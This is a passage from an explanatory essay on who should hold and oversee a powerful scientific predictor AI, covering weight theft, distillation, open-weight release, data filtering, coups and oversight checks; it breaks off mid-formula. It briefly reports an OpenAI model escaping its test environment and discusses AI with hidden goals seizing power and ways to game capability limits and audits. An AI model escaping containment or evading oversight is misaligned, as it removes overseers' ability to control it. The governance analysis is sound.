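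A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can fix a faulty guardrail or withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected, but cannot do either to a copy that someone else holds. That copy will fall behind newer models, though the chemistry it has learned will still be correct.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

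| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
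| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if someone keeps a second, less protected copy or takes a bribe.

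Limiting how fast data can leave makes large weights slow to steal. If the only exit carries one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights takes 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than six years. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful, while others expected them to be ineffective and to cripple legitimate use.

Limiting how fast data can leave the servers should hinder a predictor less than a chatbot. A probability fits into four bytes, so a limit of ten kilobytes per second allows 2,500 answers per second, compared with about three 500-word chatbot replies. This advantage shrinks if users also want to read the causal theories behind the probabilities, as LawZero intends.

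SL5 was out of reach when RAND defined it in 2024. RAND judged that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for the level. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

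Thiergart and colleagues aim to give AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the work has to start years ahead because it involves new buildings and new chips. Commercial AI chips still fall short of SL5, partly because their makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. The researchers are also unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

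The draft puts the weights on a network with no outside connections, which makes it hard to serve outside scientists. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed whether a model at SL5 could answer users at all as an open question. A custodian might carry questions in and answers out on encrypted drives once a day. A chemist screening drug candidates could tolerate the delay, but an engineer dealing with a reservoir leak could not.

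### Where the leading companies stand

In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Two of them seem to have changed little since. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was well below the level needed to stop a state like China.

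Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own account of its security is similar to RAND's. In an August 2026 risk report that Faisal describes, the company said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks, and that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them. According to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its security standard for its more dangerous models covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques.

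Less capable attackers can also get further than one might expect. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude (CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). The episode suggests that AI is making it easier to break into a company's systems, though that is only one step towards obtaining its weights.

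The companies know that they need better protection against theft. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists it among the areas that the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies.

SL3 does not cover the most worrying potential thieves of a scientific predictor, states with weapons programmes, which may have the skill and materials that a lone criminal lacks.

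Securing the weights doesn't prevent a rival from building its own predictor. In a later report, RAND extends its framework to the design know-how behind AI progress, and finds it much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. LawZero has published much of the Predictor's design, so a state that couldn't steal the weights could try to train its own version. Weight security may therefore delay a state's access to the technology by some years rather than prevent it permanently.

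### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. RAND includes it among the 38 ways to steal weights because the copy can end up with similar abilities.

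On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

How much training on American models' answers has helped Chinese models catch up is in dispute. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Each side has an interest in its own version. Settling the dispute would require details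 of how the Chinese models were trained and an estimate of how good they would have been without the American answers.

A predictor's answers could be especially good training data for a rival's model. Suppose the rival wants its model to learn that the chance of illness from the water in the engineer's reservoir is 0.34. With only records of who fell ill and who didn't, it would need about 960 cases to estimate the chance to within three percentage points, but it could get the number from the Predictor in one answer.

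An early experiment on distillation shows how much more a model can learn from another model's probabilities than from correct labels alone. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a speech recogniser on 3% of their data. It classified 44.5% of new sound samples correctly when it learned from the correct labels, and 57.0% when it learned from the probabilities that a fully trained model gave to each possible label. A model trained on all the data reached 58.9%.

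However, those probabilities covered thousands of possible labels at once, while the Predictor returns one number per question. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, that number carries less than seven bits of information. A chatbot's 500-word reply carries a few thousand bits, and it may show each step of a method that the student model can learn to repeat. The student model therefore probably learns more per question about how to solve problems from text, and more about whether a particular claim is true from a calibrated probability. Nobody has compared the two using a Scientist AI.

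If the Predictor can write out text word by word, as Bengio and colleagues expect, a rival could also collect both the text and the probabilities behind every word, but would have to ask many more questions.

The usual defence is to limit how many questions each account can ask, which RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. At 100 questions a day each, 100 accounts would need 100 days to collect a million answers. Rounding every answer to the nearest ten percentage points would make each one less informative, but honest scientists would lose the same information.

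Distillation has a drawback for a weapon builder that theft doesn't, because the student model learns only from answers that the guardrail released. It should therefore be weakest on the subjects where the guardrail refused. The student might still be able to work out the missing answers from the rest, and the same uncertainty arises when developers remove dangerous material from training data.

### The case for releasing the weights

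The custodian might also decide to release the weights. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), Bengio described a range of openness, from fully closed models to those whose developers share everything, including the training code and data. Open-weight models, which come with the code needed to run them, are in the middle. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds sandboxes and downloads for vetted researchers as intermediate arrangements.

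| What outsiders get | What they can do | What the custodian still controls |
|---|---|---|
| An interface | Ask questions | The guardrail, the logs and every account |
| A sandbox | Experiment on the model without copying its weights | The weights and the sandbox |
| A download for vetted researchers | Run, inspect and change the model | Who gets the first copies |
| Open weights | The same, for anyone | Future releases only |
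| Weights, training code and data | Also train a new version from scratch | Future releases only |

Allowing outside scrutiny is a particularly good reason to release a predictor. LawZero's safety case depends on how rare dangerous predictors are, and nobody can compute this, so outside tests would be valuable. An auditor with her own copy could check the Predictor's calibration on any subject, search its internals for hidden goals and repeat her tests later, without permission from the organisation she is checking. Bengio said open models help his own group's safety research.

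Open weights also make users independent of the developer. A laboratory could keep its questions and data on its own computers, and it would not lose access overnight, as users of Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026.

The last argument for open weights is that they spread power, which Bengio counts as a political benefit. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who rent it from a company to serfs. It also describes an open letter in favour of open weights, whose signatories include Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and OpenAI.

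Anthropic did not sign. In its own statement, it ranks authoritarian governments gaining powerful AI as its main concern and misuse for cyberattacks and biological harm as a secondary one. It adds that whether a model's weights are open makes no difference to the main concern, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army.

### What release gives away

Releasing a model's weights gives people who would misuse it the same access as theft, without their having to steal anything. Bengio said that once models have dangerous capabilities, bad actors cannot be stopped from using open versions, because they can delete the lines of code that contain the safety conditions. A licence that forbids misuse offers little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

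Releasing a predictor's weights adds little risk if an equally good predictor is already free to download. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. A custodian that withholds its weights might therefore delay misuse by only about six months, unless other developers withhold theirs as well. Özcan and colleagues give an example of how developers' practices can differ. In 2025, Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, while DeepSeek's openly available R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, though these don't measure the same danger.

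An Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that open weights will be unsustainable in the long run but argues against fighting them now. Politicians rarely act before a disaster, and most bioterrorists fail. The median number of deaths from the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list is zero. AI should therefore make some small attack twice as damaging before it makes any attack a thousand times as damaging, and governments would ban open weights after the small one. The essay acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that AI may improve so fast that no small attack happens first.

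For a predictor, the argument has two further weaknesses. First, a ban on new releases after the first attack would not delete the copies people already had, so the last model released before the ban would have to be safe enough to leave in circulation permanently. Second, the warning depends on attackers trying plans that mostly fail. An attacker who learns from a calibrated predictor that his plan has a 2% chance of success may wait until he has a better one, so the first attack anyone notices might not be small.

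### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank give data only to approved users. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

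Downloads for vetted researchers are the weak point, because a single leak turns them into an open release. If 200 laboratories each have a copy, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak within a year is 63% (1 − 0.995^200). In 2023, a copy of Meta's Llama model appeared online about a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers. Medical databases can leak too, but a leaked model that helps build weapons endangers people who never agreed to take part in the research.

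A sandbox avoids this problem and still allows most of the scrutiny. An auditor could measure calibration and examine the internals on the custodian's computers, but she would have to trust that the custodian had given her the same model it uses. Tiered access keeps more of the scientific benefit of openness than of the political one, because the custodian still decides who gets access.

The tiers also require an agreed way to measure danger. Özcan and colleagues find no common standard for deciding which advanced models are safe to release, and the companies that test their models use their own thresholds.

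### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If weights may leak or go public, developers can try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data they had filtered with a list of terms and then a classifier to remove documents related to biological threats.

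The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats did not fully restore the knowledge. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as earlier methods that suppress knowledge after training. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

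The Arc Institute also left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, out of the training data for Evo 2. Evo 2 is an open-weight model from the same family as the one that designed working phage genomes. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model predicted the excluded viruses poorly, as intended. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained it further on 110 viruses that infect people, and it improved on viruses it had not seen. The recovery was modest, with a score of 0.6 on one task related to immunity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

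Filtering worked much less well for hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights in November.

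The results probably differ because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove, while the questions in *Deep Ignorance* depended more on specific facts. The models also differ greatly in size and ability, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of model capability.

### Whether a predictor would fill the gaps

Filtering the training data would be hard for a Scientist AI, because its purpose is to find causes that nobody has written down. Suppose LawZero removes every document stating that the chemical in the reservoir is toxic. There would still be other records, such as a factory's rules on protective clothing, hospital admissions after an old spill and studies of similar molecules. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 5% probability that the chemical is toxic. If these three clues are independent, and each is five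 times as likely if the chemical is toxic than if it isn't, together they raise the probability to 87%. To prevent this, LawZero would have to remove the clues too, including a good deal of ordinary chemistry and medicine.

Language models can already do a simple version of this. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then state that the city was Paris, although no training document said so. It succeeded at several such tasks but was unreliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complex.

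Nobody has run such a test on a Scientist AI, so the following argument is untested. A system that weighs causal theories should be better than a language model at recovering general regularities, such as which kinds of molecule are poisonous. It should be much worse at recovering details that can't be derived from a theory, such as the exact genome of a particular virus or a trick that one laboratory found by accident. For those, an honest Predictor would return an uncertain probability. A skilled user could still use that answer to see what he is missing and ask which experiment would settle it. He could also add a missing document to the context, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

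Filtering also weakens the guardrail, which cannot flag a dangerous answer about a chemical that the Predictor wrongly rates as harmless. That error would mislead the poisoner, but it would also lead the engineer to keep supplying contaminated water.

A custodian could release a version trained on filtered data, accepting that the model might reconstruct some of what is missing, and keep a version trained on all the data for the guardrail and approved scientists. The withheld version would then be the main target for theft.

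## Who should hold a powerful predictor and who should watch the holder

Suppose the campaign manager who wanted to know which waterworks employee leaked a report becomes director of the organisation that holds the predictor. He no longer needs an account, an approved purpose or a reference. If the guardrail blocks his question about the leak, he can tell a technician to switch it off. Good security against outsiders also helps him, because it keeps them from finding out what he asks.

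### Why the predictor would not object

People who give orders usually need other people to carry them out. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders' power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, but a leader with capable enough AI might not. They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people rely on. And a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at developing weapons, planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

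If LawZero's safety case holds, a predictor has no hidden goals, which makes secret loyalties less likely. It cannot replace soldiers by itself, though a scaffold that acts on its answers could replace some office staff. The danger from exclusive access stays the same. The Predictor computes the chance that an order to arrest judges would succeed just as it computes the chance that a glue will hold, and nothing in its training would make it withhold either number.

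Suppose a plan to cancel an election needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all 20 go along is 12% (0.9^20). If a predictor and some software do the work of 15 of them, the chance rises to 59% (0.9^5). If the leader also uses the predictor to pick five officials who each have only a 2% chance of objecting, it rises to 90% (0.98^5). Real officials influence one another, so one public refusal could still stop the plan.

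A commenter on the LessWrong forum's summary of *AI-enabled coups* noted that a plotter would have to trust his AI when he could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself. That risk should make some plotters hesitate, but a predictor that really had no hidden goals would remove it.

A company can train an agent to refuse illegal orders, even from its own executives. LawZero's design rules this out for the Predictor, which must have no preferences about outcomes, not even for elections over coups. Any refusal must therefore come from people or from the scaffold, which the custodian can rewrite.

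### Four possible custodians

| Custodian | Who decides | Who can inspect | What restrains abuse | How it has failed or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Executives and a board | Auditors it admits, and regulators with legal powers | Law, competitors, staff who can quit | It could keep its best model for its own use |
| A nonprofit | A board with a charitable mission | Funders and invited experts | Its charter, and funders who can stop paying | OpenAI's nonprofit board could not make its decision stick in 2023 |
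| A state | Ministers, generals or a head of government | Legislators and courts, if secrecy laws let them | Elections, courts, a free press | The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades |
| An international body | Member states, by vote | Inspectors from several countries | Members' distrust of one another | The Baruch Plan of 1946 never took effect |

A company could hold the predictor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition lets customers choose between models on sale, but it doesn't reveal what a company does with a model it keeps to itself. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more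 powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Restricting a scientific predictor to internal use would protect the public from the poisoner, who could no longer query it, but would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. The company could use the predictor to choose which drugs to patent or to forecast how a regulator would vote, and outsiders might see only that the company was unusually successful.

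In September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The board could restrain a company only if it had the power to enter and inspect it.

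A nonprofit could hold the predictor. Bengio founded LawZero to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and LawZero describes itself as "insulated from market pressures". It also wants AI to be a global public good. That aim concerns who should benefit from a predictor, but somebody still has to decide which questions it may answer and who may override the guardrail.

OpenAI's history shows how a nonprofit can lose control of what it owns. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board. The old board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it needed the staff and the investors to keep the company running.

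LawZero has no such investors, but Canada and Germany together awarded it $300 million in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). The chip maker NVIDIA also supports LawZero. Public money could make LawZero dependent on the two governments, but it also gives them a way to insist on outside checks before the predictor is finished and can be abused.

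A state could hold the predictor. Elected governments have a better claim than any company to decide what the public may know, and they can punish misuse. But they also have armies, police and secrecy laws, which could help them misuse a predictor and hide the misuse. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then built a huge secret programme to make them, helped by the treaty's lack of inspectors. A state could also secretly use a predictor to develop weapons or identify opponents. Even in a democracy, legislators might not have the clearance to see what the defence ministry had asked it.

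In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio argued that a multilateral network of laboratories should research safe and defensive AI. He was mainly worried about rogue AI, but a network would also help against a rogue custodian. If laboratories in four countries each ran the predictor, one director could not deny the others access, and they could compare their logs and answers. But each extra copy would be another target for thieves.

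The United States proposed a more ambitious arrangement for nuclear energy in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority. The authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest and send inspectors anywhere. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

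The same dispute over who moves first could arise with a predictor. The leading country would have to share its weights before it knew whether the controls worked, while the others would have to accept inspections before they received anything. Verification would also be harder in one respect, because inspectors can seal a uranium plant but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of the weights.

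Regulators could more easily notice someone training a new predictor. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that AI has been easier to govern because large training runs need scarce computing power and energy, which regulators can track. LawZero plans to train its full system from scratch, so training a rival version would probably also require computing power and energy that regulators could track.

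An international network is the best of the four options at preventing a single director or government from taking control, but it is the least likely to exist soon. A nonprofit that gives outsiders in several countries real powers over the weights would be a more practical start, and LawZero's funding already involves two countries.

### International proposals in late 2026

More than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter in October 2026 calling for an international body on AI containment. According to Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, the body would standardise containment practices and keep a record, eventually public, of every security incident in which an AI system escapes its limits. The letter followed a summer in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment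 and into other companies' systems.

A record of escapes would not include the director's questions, because a predictor that answers its own custodian has not escaped. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a broader "technology stability board" to regulate testing, evaluation and release. The board's testing rules could still apply to a model that is kept for internal use and so falls outside its release rules.

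The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

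The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, support an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. But in October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)). An international body could supervise only the custodians whose governments had joined, so without both the US and China, it might not cover the most powerful predictor.

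### Checks that do not depend on the director

One check that needs no treaty is for a custodian to encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose seven people hold shares of the key, and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency.

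| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders agree to an abuse | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 97% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 48% |

Requiring five of seven shares looks like a good compromise, but only if the holders are independent. If the director appoints all seven, the chance of abuse may be close to what it would be if he controlled the predictor alone. A court, a scientific academy, an opposition party and a foreign government could each appoint some of them. The arrangement can also expose a plot, because someone who needs five shares has to approach at least five people, and any of them can report it.

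Once the model is running, whoever controls the servers can ask it anything, and the key-holders can do little to stop them. Changing the scaffold or switching off the guardrail should therefore require the same five approvals, and the hardware should run only code approved in this way.

A public log could list how many questions the predictor answers each month in each category, such as toxicology or predictions about named people, without publishing the questions. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that deletions are visible. The count would jump if a government asked one question about each of 40 million adults, but a plan that needs 60 questions would go unnoticed among a million others. The custodian could also mislabel questions or leave them out. Inspectors could look for missing questions by comparing the log with the computing time used. If the logged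 questions account for only 60% of that time, the custodian has to explain the rest.

Outside auditors could read some of the questions. If 60 of a million questions belong to an abusive plan, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of including at least one. A sample of 40,000 has a 91% chance, but one person reading a question a minute would need about four months to finish it. Auditors would do better to focus on sensitive categories and on every question for which someone overrode the guardrail. They could also check that the model in use matches the one they tested. They may still miss a harmful question that looks routine, such as whether a certain judge will attend a conference.

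Staff can learn things that no log contains, such as why the director wants an answer or whether he has a second copy of the weights. If the director asks the predictor only one question about an engineer, the most likely witness is the technician he tells to switch off the guardrail. The technician needs someone outside the organisation to report to, protection from dismissal, and a legal right to disclose secrets to that person. Automation weakens this check because a custodian that needs fewer staff has fewer potential witnesses. A custodian could require two people to be present for every override, even if one could do the job.

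The last check is a separate body that defines harm and sets the guardrail's thresholds. Otherwise, the director could leave harm to his critics out of the definition. The body could publish and digitally sign each version, and the guardrail would accept only signed versions. This would detect a quiet change to the rules, but not a copy of the predictor that runs without a guardrail. The definition should cover the custodian's own questions and include events such as "officials use an answer to prevent a lawful election". The body would also need a fast procedure for urgent cases, such as an engineer dealing with a contaminated reservoir.

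Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties and enforceable rules against misuse. They also want AI projects to share their systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A parliament or court could have its own access to a predictor and ask what the government's plans would lead to. This would reduce the government's advantage from exclusive access, though the government could still ask abusive questions.

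In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and admitted that it did not know how to design the mechanism. More recently, in *Introducing AI Futures*, it set the aim that no single actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest.

### Limiting how well a model predicts

Another way to limit a custodian's power is to limit the model itself. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

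log-perplexity = average of −ln P(actual next token | text so far)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

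On code that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to about 45%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

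On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but crossing each threshold would require evidence of sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

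Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149 on an index of overall capability. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

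The second drawback is that companies could make their loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that he would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

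In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, which he considers uncertain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress.

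Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. As an extreme example of cheating, they describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once if it ended.

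### Whether the limit would bind a predictor

At first sight, a limit on prediction should restrict a predictor more than an agent. An agent can improve through reinforcement learning on whole tasks even if its perplexity stays the same. But LawZero's Predictor offers only accurate prediction, and LawZero rules out any training that rewards it for the effects of its answers.

But perplexity measures how well a model predicts what people write, while a Scientist AI's main job is to estimate what is true. It could be poor at predicting the next word of a chemist's blog and still be very good at judging whether the chemist is right. Its scientific answers could also improve, with no change to the underlying network or to its score on OpenAI's code, if it used more computing time to average over more explanations or if a custodian added private laboratory data to the context. A protein predictor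 that never reads text has no perplexity score on code.

Regulators could measure scientific prediction directly by collecting untested claims, waiting for the results, and averaging −ln P, where P is the probability the predictor gave to each outcome that occurred. A predictor that gave every true outcome 99% would score 0.010, and one that gave 91% would score about 0.094. A limit based on this score would bind a Scientist AI much more tightly, but it would apply equally to predictions about vaccines and poisons.

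The custodian could also cheat easily. He could have the scaffold halve the log-odds of every answer during the test, which turns 99% into 91% and makes the score more than nine times worse, then double the log-odds afterwards to recover the original answers. An auditor would need access to the Predictor itself, behind the scaffold, to rule this out.

Pachocki would lift the limit once developers can understand and monitor what their models do, which also suits agents better than predictors. If LawZero succeeds, its Predictor might meet this condition early, because people could inspect its reasons and it would have no hidden goals. The limit could then be lifted while the director was still free to ask the Predictor anything. A condition written for predictors would also have to cover the custodian, for example by requiring independent key-holders and a definition of harm that he cannot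 change.

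## When attackers and defenders have the same predictor

Access rules and weight security can delay the spread of a predictor, but a rival could still train its own. Eventually the poisoner and the engineer might both have one. The poisoner could use his to look for a chemical that the engineer's treatment plant does not remove, and she could use hers to find and fix the same weakness. The outcome depends on which of them the predictor helps more.

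The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure it by how much an attacker has to invest, compared with the defender, to reach a given level of success. Earlier writers often treated this ratio as fixed for a given technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can change even when both sides increase their investments equally.

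### Why the balance can tip twice

Their clearest example concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D. The attacker can then expect to have

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers rise and then fall:

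| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so defenders miss most of what attackers find. Defenders miss little once both sides find nearly all the flaws. Better tools have the same effect as more effort, so an AI system that finds flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later.

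The formula assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. That is likely if both use the same predictor, because it gives identical answers to identical questions about the same code. New flaws help the attacker, so the defender has to find most flaws faster than programmers add more.

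The later shift towards defense also requires defenders to be able to cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles. If it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, two in 10 missiles get through on average, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

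The zero-day formula counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone still has to write a fix and get people to install it.

### When thinking speeds up and installation does not

Suppose an attack takes 60 days of thinking. The defense takes 10 days of thinking and 30 days of installation, so a defender who starts on the same day finishes after 40 days, 20 days before the attack is ready. Now suppose a predictor makes thinking ten times faster for both. The attack takes 6 days and the defense takes 31, which leaves the defender exposed for 25 days.

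If thinking becomes s times faster on both sides, the exposure in days is

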